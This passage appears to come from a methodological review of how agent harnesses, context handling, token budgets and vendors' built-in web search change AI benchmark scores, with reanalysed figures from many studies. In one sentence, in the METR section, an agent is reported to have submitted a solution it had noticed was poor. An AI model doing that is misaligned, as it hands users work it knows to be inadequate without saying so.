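The harness made almost no difference for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, but Inkling did clearly worse in Pi than in the other two harnesses. Dan and colleagues also split the variance in whether each attempt succeeded. The task explained 31.7%, the model 2.65%, the harness 0.29% and the pairing of model and harness 0.36%. The rest was variation between attempts at the same task. This calculation differs from the variance formula for average scores, which leaves out the tasks.

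GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved over 95% of the tasks in every harness, so a better harness could raise their scores by only a few points. On the 51 hardest tasks, Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode, a gap of 22 points. Kimi K3's gap was 4 tasks, or 8 points, and GLM-5.3's was one task. Easy tasks therefore make the harness effect look smaller for two of the three models, though 51 tasks are too few to measure it precisely.

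Liu and Han also blocked internet access, and they used more tasks, so they could estimate the harness effect fairly precisely. They compared three pairs of harnesses on each of four models, which gives twelve differences. For eight of these, the 90% confidence interval rules out a difference of more than 5 points in either direction.

Some combinations of model and harness did produce large differences, but in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. The gap coincided with responses that hit the output limit, which OpenCode does not ask the model to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks over two runs. An evaluator who tested only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about how OpenCode performs with the other.

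### Cost

Harnesses with similar success rates can differ greatly in token use and cost. In Dan and colleagues' test, Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi, while GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses. Liu and Han also found that the size of the difference depends on the model. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for another it cost three to four times as much.

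They trace the differences to three things:

- the instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step
- how much of the earlier conversation it keeps
- how many steps the model takes

A harness that sends little text at each step can still be the most expensive if the model needs many more steps.

Vats and Golev report a far larger difference in cost. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line tasks:

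| | Success, Qwen | Success, MiniMax | Tokens per solved task, Qwen | Tokens per solved task, MiniMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

Each model's success rate is similar across harnesses, but OpenCode appears to use about 40 times as many tokens as Goose. Part of this difference probably comes from how the tokens were counted. Vats and Golev added up prompt, output and cached tokens for OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK, but had only a single total from the harness for Goose.

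A rough calculation suggests that Goose's token total leaves something out. With Qwen, Goose solved 24 of 50 tasks at 28,142 tokens per solved task, or about 13,500 per attempted task. Attempts averaged 18 turns, so each turn used only about 750 tokens. That is very little for an agent, which normally resends its instructions and the conversation so far at every turn. The same calculation gives about 26,000 tokens per turn for OpenCode.

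Vats and Golev mention differences in how tokens are counted as a possible cause of the 40-fold ratio but still consider it robust. The comparison between OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK is more reliable because both totals include the same kinds of tokens. OpenCode used 1.4 times as many tokens as OpenHands-SDK with Qwen and 1.8 times as many with MiniMax.

Vats and Golev's success rates are also uncertain. Their main results give MiniMax a 38% success rate in Goose, but a separate breakdown of failures in the same paper lists 17 solved tasks, or 34%. Using the counts from that breakdown increases the largest gap between harnesses from 8 percentage points to 10. They also used OpenRouter without fixing which provider served the model, so the models may not have been exactly the same in all three harnesses.

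Costs also differed between harnesses in web research. In Starace's Level 2 results, a correct answer from Gemini cost $0.23 in Planner-then-Executor and $0.49 in ReAct. Planner-then-Executor was also more accurate. These costs are estimates from logged tokens, and the logs do not always include work done by vendors' own search tools.

### How large a gap chance can produce

τ-bench (the same benchmark as TAU-bench) tests agents on customer-service conversations. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, ran three models in the benchmark's four harnesses on 15 shopping tasks. GPT-4o had the largest gap, with an average score of 0.667 in one harness and 0.400 in another. That is 26.7 points, almost as large as the Opus gap on GAIA, but it amounts to only 4 tasks.

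One combination, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the tool-calling harness, was run twice without any changes. Its score rose from 0.733 to 0.867 because two tasks that had failed now passed. Sonnet led the other two models in this harness by one task in the first run, and would have led by three if the second run had been used instead.

None of the three models showed a statistically significant difference between its best and worst harness. GPT-4o did better on 6 tasks and worse on 2 in its best harness than in its worst, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time. But the same harness came last for all three models, which suggests that some of the effect is real.

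The gap between the best and worst of several harnesses is always zero or more, so even identical harnesses will usually show one. If a share *f* of tasks changes outcome when an evaluator repeats a run, and each harness makes *n* attempts, the expected gap from chance alone is roughly:

expected gap ≈ *c* × √(*f* / 2*n*)

The constant *c* is 1.69 for three harnesses and 2.06 for four. It comes from the average range of that many draws from a normal distribution. In the τ-bench rerun, 2 of 15 tasks changed outcome, or 13%, which matches the median that Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks. Using 13% throughout gives these estimates:

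| Test | Attempts per harness | Harnesses | Expected gap from chance | Observed gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench | 15 | 4 | 14 points | 20 to 27 points |
| Vats and Golev | 50 | 3 | 6 points | 2 to 8 points |
| GAIA Level 2, without the tool fault | 205 to 258 | 3 | about 3 points | 6 to 28 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 | 642 | 3 | 2 points | 0.9 to 7.5 points |

The estimates are rough because the share of changed outcomes varies between benchmarks. It is probably lower on SWE-Bench Pro V2, where most tasks pass in every harness. Still, chance could account for about half of the τ-bench gaps and for most or all of what Vats and Golev found, but not for the largest gaps on GAIA or for Inkling's result.

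### Why the results differ

Sample size explains some of the disagreement, and evaluators have tested this directly by repeating runs. The other possible explanations are context pressure, differences in tools, task length and harness quality.

Context pressure arises when a conversation approaches the maximum length the model can handle. Researchers have tested its effect by changing that limit or how the harness manages the conversation. Liu and Han report that Lewis (2026) found that a package of context-management methods nearly doubled a small model's score at a 20,000-token limit. According to *When the harness decides success* (2026), Fan and colleagues compared five methods at several limits and found that the choice of method mattered more as the limit shrank. The benefit came mainly from keeping the conversation within the limit. Letting the agent recover text that the harness had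 removed did not improve accuracy.

Context management can also reduce scores. *Beyond the Model* (2026) tested individual components in a small modular harness on ProgramBench, where agents build whole software repositories. Compressing the context lowered the score by 4.86 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 3.85 points for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The agent must remember detailed requirements over a long run, and compression can remove them from the context.

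These findings help explain the small gaps on SWE-Bench Pro V2. Dan and colleagues gave every model a million-token context, so the harness rarely had to deal with a full one. The same harnesses might well differ more under a 20,000-token limit. The context limit did cause failures on GAIA, where some attempts, mostly by Haiku in Planner-Actor-Rater, ended because the prompt had become too long. Shortening the conversation also triggered the `web_fetch` fault.

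Experiments have fairly tested differences in tools for coding but not for web research. A command line is often enough for coding because it already lets an agent read, search and edit files, so separate file tools add convenience more than new abilities. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 did about as well with only a command line as with separate file tools, and Liu and Han cite a study by Fan and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion for capable models. Web search is different because an agent that can't find a page can't use its contents. The coding tests above that blocked the internet can't show how much a vendor's search tool contributes.

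The Binding Constraint Thesis predicts large harness effects on long tasks. Starace's results seem to support it, since all five models had larger gaps at Level 2 than at Level 1 once the affected attempts were removed. But Level 2 questions are also harder, and much of the increase comes from comparisons with ReAct, which has different tools. The coding results are evidence that length alone does not produce large harness effects. SWE-Bench Pro V2 tasks can take millions of tokens, yet two of the three models had gaps below 2 points. Liu and Han's 45 hardest tasks would each take a skilled programmer at least an hour, and no pair of harnesses differed significantly on them when results were averaged over seven models. A proper test would vary task length while keeping difficulty and tools the same, which none of these studies did.

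The quality of the harnesses probably matters too. Liu and Han, and Dan and colleagues, compared harnesses that programmers already use and found similar average success rates. Starace compared two purpose-built harnesses with a default agent, so a weaker baseline may have widened the gaps. *Beyond the Model* offers some direct evidence about individual parts of a harness. A good set of tools and task-specific helper agents gave the most consistent gains, while general-purpose helper agents lowered scores. However, two working harnesses can differ substantially, as the 18-point gap for Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows.

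The most useful missing experiment on vendor-provided tools would be to run ReAct and Planner-Actor-Rater on the same GAIA questions, each with Inspect's browser and then with the vendor's search tool. The experiment is small, and repeating each of the four combinations several times would show how much of the 28-point Opus gap comes from the loop and how much from the tools.

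## Testing a model inside its vendor's own agent software

An evaluator can test a Claude model in Claude Code, which Anthropic built for it, or in a common harness that runs every vendor's models the same way. A higher score in Claude Code has two possible explanations. Claude Code may be a good harness that would help any model, in which case the score from the common harness understates what Claude can do. Or Claude may have a home advantage, doing unusually well in Claude Code because Anthropic developed the two together.

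A home advantage is a form of interaction between model and harness. To measure it, an evaluator needs models A and B from different vendors, each run in both vendors' harnesses:

home advantage = ½ × [(A in harness A − A in harness B) + (B in harness B − B in harness A)]

Suppose model A scores 70 in its own harness and 62 in B's, while model B scores 66 in A's harness and 60 in its own. The home advantage, or the average gain from running a model in its own harness, is ½ × (8 − 6) = 1 point. Harness A is better by 7 points on average, which accounts for nearly all of model A's 8-point gain. None of the comparisons below includes all four combinations of model and harness, so they can show whether a vendor's harness raises a score but usually not why.

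### Four possible causes

A vendor's harness could raise a model's score through training, prompts, context management or a larger token budget. Experiments have measured the effects of context management and larger token budgets. The evidence shows that vendors tailor training and prompts, but not how many points this adds.

A vendor can train a model inside its own harness until the model is familiar with that harness's tool names, argument formats and way of editing files. Anthropic trains Claude on its own tool formats, and its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 says Claude learned web search with access to full documents, not just short extracts. Other companies can train for the same harnesses. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, built a training system that accepts any agent software, and mlabonne (2026) names Claude Code, Droid and OpenCode as examples. An evaluator could measure how much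 such training helps by changing only the names and edit formats of Claude Code's tools and rerunning the same tasks.

Prompts are the second possible cause. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, says the prompts in Claude Code and Codex are much more elaborate than those in its own harnesses. For example, they tell the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks. When MiniMax tested its M2.5 model in Claude Code, it replaced the default system prompt. The default may have suited M2.5 less well than it suits Claude, but MiniMax gives no score for M2.5 with the default prompt.

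There is clearer evidence that context management improves scores. Anthropic tested its models on BrowseComp-Plus, a research benchmark with a fixed collection of documents, in a harness that cleared old tool results. Adding a memory tool raised Opus 4.5's score from 67.6% to 72.9% and the smaller Haiku 4.5's from 52.5% to 54.7%, in single runs. Future AGI's *Coding Agent Harness Benchmarks* (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which a harness shortened old tool results and reacted when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The number of tasks solved rose from 43 to 72 out of 169. The same harness helped three other models without retuning, so the benefit did not depend on pairing a vendor's model with that vendor's harness.

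A larger token budget can improve results in any harness. Future AGI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of cyberattack skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%. If a vendor tests its model in its own harness with a large budget, and an outside evaluator uses a common harness with a small budget, the difference in scores can look like a benefit of the vendor's harness.

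### METR's comparison of Claude Code and Codex

METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes about half the time. It measures this with two harnesses of its own. One is a simple ReAct loop. In the other, Triframe, one copy of the model gives advice before every action, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals. Critics suspected that these harnesses led METR to underestimate the models, given how much work Anthropic and OpenAI had put into their own harnesses.

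In February 2026, METR tested two models in their vendors' own harnesses on its new task suite, which includes 69 families of software tasks from a collection called HCAST. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and compared the results with existing measurements of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. The budget per attempt was 8 million tokens for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5 in either harness. METR added messages telling the agents how much of the budget remained. It also inspected tasks on which the vendor's harness did much worse, and rescored correct answers that the grader had rejected because of extra spaces or line breaks.

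METR then used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and recalculates the time horizon for each one. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, which is almost exactly even. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so GPT-5 probably did somewhat worse in its vendor's harness, although the difference was not statistically significant.

These results are evidence against a large advantage for the vendors' harnesses, but they do not show that the harnesses are equal. In METR's preliminary measurements with its two harnesses swapped, Opus seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. Claude Code and Codex were therefore compared with whichever METR harness seemed better for each model. An evaluator using a single harness for both models might have found a larger gap.

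The token budget probably does not explain the result for Claude Code. Its score was still rising near the 8-million-token limit, so METR repeated the test with 32 million tokens, and the preliminary time horizon barely changed.

Programmers normally check in on these agents as they work, but METR's tasks allow no human input. Some of the agents' mistakes suggest that the vendors designed the harnesses with those check-ins in mind. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering further help, although there was no user. In one run, Opus in Claude Code noticed only at the last step of its plan that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. METR thinks that extra instructions against giving up early could moderately improve the results.

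METR also tested GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, the version OpenAI specialised for coding, which may be much better at using Codex. METR doubts that GPT-5-Codex would more than double the time horizon, but a smaller gain could still be considerable. Earlier tests with Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also showed no major improvement from vendor harnesses. All of these models are now at least a year old, and vendors may have trained newer ones more heavily in their own harnesses.

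### GPT models in Codex and in a plain terminal

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit, found a clear advantage for Codex on the original 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares Codex with Terminus-2, which gives the model a command line and no other tools:

| | Terminus-2 | Codex | Score reported by OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% | 57.7% |
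| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% | 54.4% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% |

Codex raises scores by 4 points for the largest model and 12 to 15 points for the smaller ones, and it raised the older GPT-5's score by 25 points. GPT-5.4's reported score is 3 points above the score CAIS got in Codex, so something besides the harness also differed.

Claude models did about as well or better in the plain terminal, Terminus-2, than in Anthropic's reported results. Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% against a reported 51.6%, and Opus 4.6 scored 56.7% against a reported 53.4%. The choice of harness determines which vendor leads. Opus 4.6 beats GPT-5.4 by 6.2 points in Terminus-2, but GPT-5.4 leads by 4.3 points in the vendors' reported scores.

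This pattern fits the idea that OpenAI's models depend on the tools they trained with, but doesn't prove it. Codex may be better than a bare command line for any model, and CAIS did not run Claude in Codex. Time limits may also matter. CAIS stopped every attempt after 100 minutes, and earlier work with the same two harnesses found that a larger budget per task closed the gap for OpenAI models.

A smaller test used models from neither vendor. Morph (2026), a company that sells coding tools, reports that a team at the research institute imec ran two open models on 64 SWE-Bench Pro tasks. Qwen3.8-27B solved 33 tasks in Claude Code, 31 in Codex and 28 in Pi. GLM-5.3-Flash solved 32, 33 and 32 respectively. Neither model did clearly better in Claude Code or Codex than in Pi, which suggests that those two harnesses are not much better for every model, although 64 tasks are too few to rule out a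 gain of several points.

### The conflicting scores for Claude Opus 4.5

Zhang and colleagues use Claude Opus 4.5's scores on SWE-Bench Pro as evidence for the Binding Constraint Thesis. They report 45.9% in the standard harness from Scale, the company behind the benchmark, and 55.4% in Claude Code, but only the first figure has a clear source. The 9.5-point gap is about twice the 4.9 points that separate six leading models in Scale's harness.

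The 45.9% comes from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's official leaderboard. Scale ran Opus 4.5 in the SWE-agent harness, with up to 250 turns and no cost limit, and reports a margin of ±3.6 points. Several newer models on the same leaderboard ran in mini-swe-agent instead, so even these standardised scores do not all come from the same harness.

Zhang and colleagues cite Morph's website for the 55.4%, but the page no longer has that entry. An April chart by Quesma (2026) lists "Claude Code (Opus 4.5)" at 55.4% and labels the score self-reported, but gives no details of the run. Anthropic's system card reports 51.6% with extended thinking and 52.0% without it, averaged over five runs, and does not name the harness.

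The 55.4% figure may come from a mix-up. AI Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, lists it as the score of MiniMax M2.5, and MiniMax ran its SWE-Bench Pro tests in Anthropic's Claude Code. Someone could have mistaken that score for one from Anthropic's own model, Opus 4.5. Nothing confirms this, and a real run of Opus 4.5 may have produced the same number.

The lower figure for Claude Code comes from Augment Code, which sells a competing agent called Auggie. *Auggie tops SWE-Bench Pro* (Joobandi, 2026) reports 49.75% for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, 50.21% in the coding product Cursor and 51.80% in Auggie, all on the same 731 tasks. Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)*, another collection of results, lists a separate SWE-agent run at 51.6%.

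| Harness | Opus 4.5 score | Source |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 45.9% | Scale Labs |
| Claude Code | 49.75% | Joobandi |
| Cursor | 50.2% | Joobandi |
| Terminus-2 | 51.4% | CAIS |
| SWE-agent | 51.6% | Wizwand |
| Auggie | 51.8% | Joobandi |
| Not named | 51.6% and 52.0% | Anthropic |
| Claude Code | 55.4% | Original run unknown |

All but the highest and lowest scores are within about 2 points of one another. If 13% of tasks change outcome when an evaluator repeats a run, as Liu and Han found on hard coding tasks, two identical runs on 731 tasks will differ by less than 1.96 × √(0.13 / 731), or 2.6 points, 95% of the time. Chance could therefore account for Auggie's 2-point lead over Claude Code, which Joobandi attributes to Auggie's better code search. The post also reports that Auggie solved 15 more tasks than Cursor and 17 more than Claude Code, but its percentages imply about 12 and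 15.

Chance alone probably does not explain why Scale's score is so far below the others. The harness is one possible reason, but the two SWE-agent scores differ by almost 6 points, so the name of the harness is not enough to explain the gap. The runs also had different limits and safeguards. For example, CAIS hid each repository's history and blocked GitHub so that agents could not look up the fix. Joobandi does not give the Claude Code version, the token budget or the number of attempts, so nobody can tell how much of the difference between 45.9% and 49.75% comes from the harness.

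The choice of score for Claude Code changes the argument that Zhang and colleagues build on it. With 49.75%, the gap to Scale's score is 3.9 points, less than the 4.9-point spread among the six models. Their factorial experiment does not depend on this comparison, but the documented scores give no sign that Opus 4.5 benefits from Claude Code on SWE-Bench Pro, since it scored at least as high in a plain terminal.

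### CORE-Bench and Claude Code

The largest reported gain from a vendor's harness is on CORE-Bench Hard, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the computations in research papers. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard team first reported that Opus 4.5 scored 42% in the team's standard harness, CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then told the team that the model did much better in a harness using Claude Code. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* (Kapoor, 2025) confirmed a score of 78%, which rose to 95% after the team corrected the grading.

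The percentages correspond to a test of 45 tasks, so the two steps look like this:

| | Tasks solved | Score |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Agent, original grading | 19 of 45 | 42.2% |
| Claude Code, original grading | 35 of 45 | 77.8% |
| Claude Code, corrected grading | 42 of 44 | 95.5% |

Changing the harness added 36 points, and the corrections added another 18. The team had set the range of acceptable answers by running each paper's code three times. When all three runs gave identical results, the grader rejected answers with tiny rounding differences. Other questions were ambiguous, and the grader accepted only one of the valid readings. The team marked Opus's answers on eight such tasks as correct and removed a ninth because its dataset was no longer online.

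Kapoor gives no corrected score for CORE-Agent, so 95% and 42% are not directly comparable. If the corrections affected only those eight tasks, CORE-Agent's corrected score would be between 43% and 61%. The harness effect would then be between 34 and 52 points, which is large either way. The team had planned to open a private test set once an agent passed 80%. Claude Code fell just short of that with the original grading and passed it with the corrected grading.

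*CORE-Bench Hard*, the leaderboard's page for the benchmark, has results for three more Claude models under the original grading:

| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code | Change in tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | +16 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | +8 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | +6 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −4 |

Each score comes from a single run. Chance could explain the loss for Opus 4.1, but not the gain for Opus 4.5. Higher spending probably doesn't explain that gain either, because the Opus 4.5 run cost $87 in Claude Code and $169 in CORE-Agent.

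Kapoor suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have tuned the Claude 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. In the second case, the shared harness is outdated, and a better one from any source would have closed much of the gap. Sonnet 4, an earlier model, also gained, which suggests that tuning of the 4.5 models does not fully explain the gap. Running GPT and Gemini models in Claude Code would help to decide between the two explanations. If they gained as much as Opus 4.5, there would be little reason to suspect that tuning gave the Claude models an advantage.

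### How harness effects differ by model

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026) analysed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's results for 18 models, mostly comparing a general-purpose harness with one designed for each benchmark. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests scientific programming, the specialised harness consistently made models more accurate and cheaper to run. On GAIA, it improved some models' results and worsened others'. The ranking of models changed substantially between harnesses on most of the benchmarks, but stayed much the same on SciCode, another scientific programming test.

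After allowing for the benchmark and the cost of each run, the choice of harness explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model did. This finding depends heavily on the general-purpose harness used as the baseline. Most of the specialised harnesses also appear on only one benchmark, so their effects are hard to separate from the benchmark's.

Gundlach and colleagues suspect that Anthropic gains from developing Claude and Claude Code together, but say that their data cannot confirm this. Their evidence is Claude Code's exceptional performance on CORE-Bench. Kapoor discusses the same four results, so they don't add independent support for the idea that a model performs better in its vendor's own agent software.

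### Choosing between a vendor's harness and a common one

Evaluators have the most reason to use a vendor's harness when they want to know what a model can achieve. An evaluator who relied on CORE-Agent would have concluded that Opus 4.5 could reproduce fewer than half of the papers, when it could already reproduce nearly all of them. Any advantage a model gets from its vendor's harness does not distort the result for this purpose, because users who run Claude in Claude Code get the same advantage.

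However, METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the vendor's harness is not always the best one available. A model can also score very differently in different products from the same vendor. Snorkel AI lists OpenAI's Astra model at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT on MBABench 2.0, a set of 101 financial modelling tasks. To estimate a model's maximum capability, Gundlach and colleagues recommend running several harnesses and taking the best result. The best of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so the evaluator should choose the harness on one set of tasks and measure the score on another.

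A common harness is better for comparing models, because it keeps differences between the vendors' software out of the result. The software developer Simon Willison notes that a SWE-bench leaderboard that uses the same system prompt for every model makes the comparison fair, but does not measure the quality of different harnesses or optimised prompts.

Identical test conditions can still suit one vendor's models better than another's. GPT-5.4 mini scored 12 points lower in CAIS's terminal harness than in Codex, while Opus 4.5 came within 0.2 points of Anthropic's reported score and Opus 4.6 exceeded it. Common harnesses can also reflect a vendor's choices. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes a simple shared harness whose prompt resembles one Anthropic used for its own models, and METR originally developed Triframe for an OpenAI model. The common-harness result is still the better guide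 for someone building a product on a plain command line, because their users will face the same handicap.

Kapoor and the leaderboard team had assumed they could switch models freely within one harness. After the CORE-Bench result, they began looking for harnesses that suit particular models. They expect vendors to keep an advantage over independent developers, because only a vendor can train the model to fit the harness. If they are right, a common harness will underestimate models more often as this training becomes widespread. Running each model in both a common harness and its vendor's would show by how much.

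## Built-in web search as part of what is measured

A vendor's agent software often includes web search, and the quality of that search affects the score too. Answering a question with built-in search takes five steps:

1. The model decides whether to search or to answer from memory.
2. The model writes a query.
3. The vendor's search system looks up the query in its index, a stored catalogue of web pages, and ranks the matches.
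4. The system takes passages from the top pages and adds them to the model's context.
5. The model writes an answer or searches again.

The decision to search, the query and the answer depend mainly on the model, while the index, the ranking and the passages returned depend mainly on the vendor's search product. A wrong answer alone doesn't show which part failed.

### What an evaluator can see and control

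This table summarises the options in OpenAI's documentation and in Anthropic's *Web search tool*, as of November 2026:

| Part | What the evaluator can see | What the evaluator can change |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to search | Each search call | OpenAI: whether search is optional or required. Anthropic: the maximum number of searches |
| Query | OpenAI: usually. Anthropic: yes | Only indirectly, through the prompt |
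| Index and ranking | Page addresses. Anthropic also gives titles and dates | Which websites to allow or block. OpenAI: whether to use only stored pages |
| Passages | OpenAI: no page text. Anthropic: cited quotations of up to 150 characters | OpenAI: roughly how much text the model gets. Anthropic: whether code filters the results |
| Answer | All of it | The prompt and model settings |

The largest gap in the transcript is the text of the search results. Anthropic returns this text in encrypted form, which Claude can reuse later in the conversation but the evaluator can't read. OpenAI provides a complete list of the URLs the model consulted if the evaluator requests it. With either vendor, an evaluator can confirm that the search found the right page, but not that the sentence containing the answer reached the model.

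Newer versions of Anthropic's web search tool let Claude filter the results with code, so a model that writes better filters may get better passages from the same search. An evaluator can turn this filtering off.

An evaluator can send the same request twice but can't ensure that both searches use the same index. A dated version of Anthropic's tool specifies the tool's features but not the pages it can find. OpenAI's option to use only stored pages prevents live page visits, but OpenAI can still update the stored copies. Neither vendor documents a way to search the index as it stood on a particular date.

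### Two small models in November 2025

Kale (2025), in *Look It Up*, tested two small models, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, with their vendors' own search. Both are now more than a year old. The models answered 783 questions about older facts, first without search and then with up to two searches per question. They also answered 288 questions about facts that had changed since their training, such as who currently holds an office. Kale checked that the answer to every question appeared in the first one or two Google results.

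| | Older facts, no search | Older facts, with search | Recent facts, with search | Recent questions on which the model searched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52.3% | 84.6% | 68.4% | 87.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.4% | 74.7% | 60.8% | 91.0% |

Neither model got any of the recent questions right without searching, so each error on them came either from not searching or from a later step. GPT-5-mini had not searched for 36 of its about 91 wrong answers (about 40%), and Haiku had not searched for 26 of about 113 (23%). When they did search, GPT-5-mini was right 78% of the time and Haiku 67%.

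Kale attributes much of the remaining failure to weak queries. But the study did not examine the quality of the sources returned, so the vendors' ranking or choice of passages could also be responsible. A page that ranks first on Google may rank much lower in another company's search.

Search could also make answers worse. On the older questions where the models searched, GPT-5-mini changed 33 of its 243 correct answers to wrong ones, and Haiku changed 26 of 244.

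Kale also asked the models to state their confidence in each answer. A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it states 80% confidence. With search, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.27 for GPT-5-mini and from 0.14 to 0.26 for Haiku. Kale concludes that search made both models overconfident.

GPT-5-mini's figures don't fully support this. A model that is right 84.6% of the time and always states complete confidence would have a gap of only 0.154, so overconfidence alone can't produce a gap of 0.27. The accuracy figure is also doubtful. Kale's breakdown shows 505 correct answers among the 681 older questions on which GPT-5-mini searched. Even if it got the other 102 right, its accuracy would be 77.5%, not 84.6%. Search clearly helped, but the size of the gain and the extent of the overconfidence are uncertain.

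### Built-in and shared search on news questions

Braintrust's *You.com vs built-in web search* (2026) compares model vendors' built-in search tools with a shared one from You.com, a company that sells search to developers. Four models answered 1,329 questions about events from 8 to 16 months earlier, with up to five searches per question. Only the OpenAI and Anthropic models also used built-in search.

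| | No search | You.com | Built-in search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 50.7% | 84.8% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.7% | 79.2% | 78.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 8.1% | 80.7% | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.8% | 79.2% | – |

The gap between the best and worst model fell from 47.9 points without search to 5.6 points with You.com. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 3.7 points lower with built-in search than with You.com (95% confidence interval: about 1 to 6 points). For Claude Sonnet 5, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

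The 3.7 points reflect more than the quality of OpenAI's index, because the two tools return results in different formats and GPT searched less often with OpenAI's tool. The number of results seems to matter less. Raising You.com's limit from 5 web results and 5 news results to 20 of each added 3.2 points for Claude and 2.4 for DeepSeek, with no clear gain for the other two models. Models skipped searching in under 1% of runs, so the decision to search rarely caused problems.

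Outcomes differed between the two search tools on 186 questions for GPT and 198 for Claude, or 14% to 15% of the total. Braintrust says that most of these differences arose because the tools returned different numbers, dates or places. Some may instead be due to chance, because each model answered each question only once per setup. On Liu and Han's hard coding tasks, a simple rerun typically changed 13% of outcomes. News questions may vary less, but only repeated runs could show how many of the differences come from the search tools.

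One question asked for the sum of two tennis statistics, 24 and 22. With You.com, a model found both values and correctly answered 46. With built-in search, it answered 44. Braintrust attributes the error to the built-in search returning no passage that contained the 24, but says this is a guess because the vendors don't reveal the passages.

Braintrust sells software for evaluating AI systems. Its article recommends You.com as the first choice for questions about recent events and ends by inviting readers to sign up for Braintrust's product. The article doesn't say whether You.com supported the work. The dataset and code are public, so other evaluators can rerun the test. You.com was the only outside search service tested, so the result doesn't show whether other services would also have beaten OpenAI's.

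Braintrust mentions that Artificial Analysis ranks search services using one fixed model, and that Vals AI compares vendors' search with independent tools on financial and legal tasks. *ShoppingComp* found that Gemini 2.5 Pro performed almost the same with built-in Google search as with an outside tool. Together with Claude's result, this suggests that built-in search does not always give a model an advantage, though the evidence covers only two models.

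### Fixed document collections

An evaluator can avoid a changing search index by giving every model the same stored documents and the same search program. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) does this for 830 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark that requires persistent web research. Its roughly 100,000 documents include pages that support each answer and related pages that could mislead an agent. Student annotators spent over 400 hours checking the supporting pages.

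Since the evaluator controls every part of the search, it is possible to change one part at a time. GPT-4.1's results show how much each contributes:

| What GPT-4.1 received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Excerpts from a search program that matches words | 14.6% |
| Excerpts from a search program that matches meaning | 35.4% |
| The same excerpts, with the option to open whole documents | 43.6% |
| All the supporting documents, with no need to search | 93.5% |

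Better ranking added 21 points, and access to whole documents added another 8. In the last row, GPT-4.1 answered nearly all the questions when given the right documents, so its main difficulty was finding them.

The search program can also change which model looks better. Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4 by 19.0% to 15.5% with the program that matches words, but Opus led by 36.1% to 28.7% with the one that matches meaning. Chance could explain Gemini's 3.5-point lead, but the gap shifted by about 11 points between the two programs.

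Other researchers can reuse the collection to test different ways of searching. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), for example, gives agents terminal commands to search the same documents without an index. *CAFE* (2026) notes that live search reflects realistic browsing conditions but makes a test harder to control and reproduce. A fixed collection is less realistic, and it can't be used to measure how good a vendor's own search is.

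Chen and colleagues' selection of questions may also favor OpenAI's search. They used OpenAI's o3 model with web search to find the supporting pages for their collection, and dropped 124 of BrowseComp's 1,266 questions because o3 failed to provide evidence.

A collection of 100,000 documents is also tiny compared with the web. Chen and colleagues enlarged it to nearly 10 million and report that their conclusions stayed the same. The better search program stayed ahead, but its lead with Qwen3-32B shrank from 6.9 points to 1.7. They tested only two models on the larger collection, both weak, so the effect on stronger agents is unknown.

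### What a smaller gap between models means

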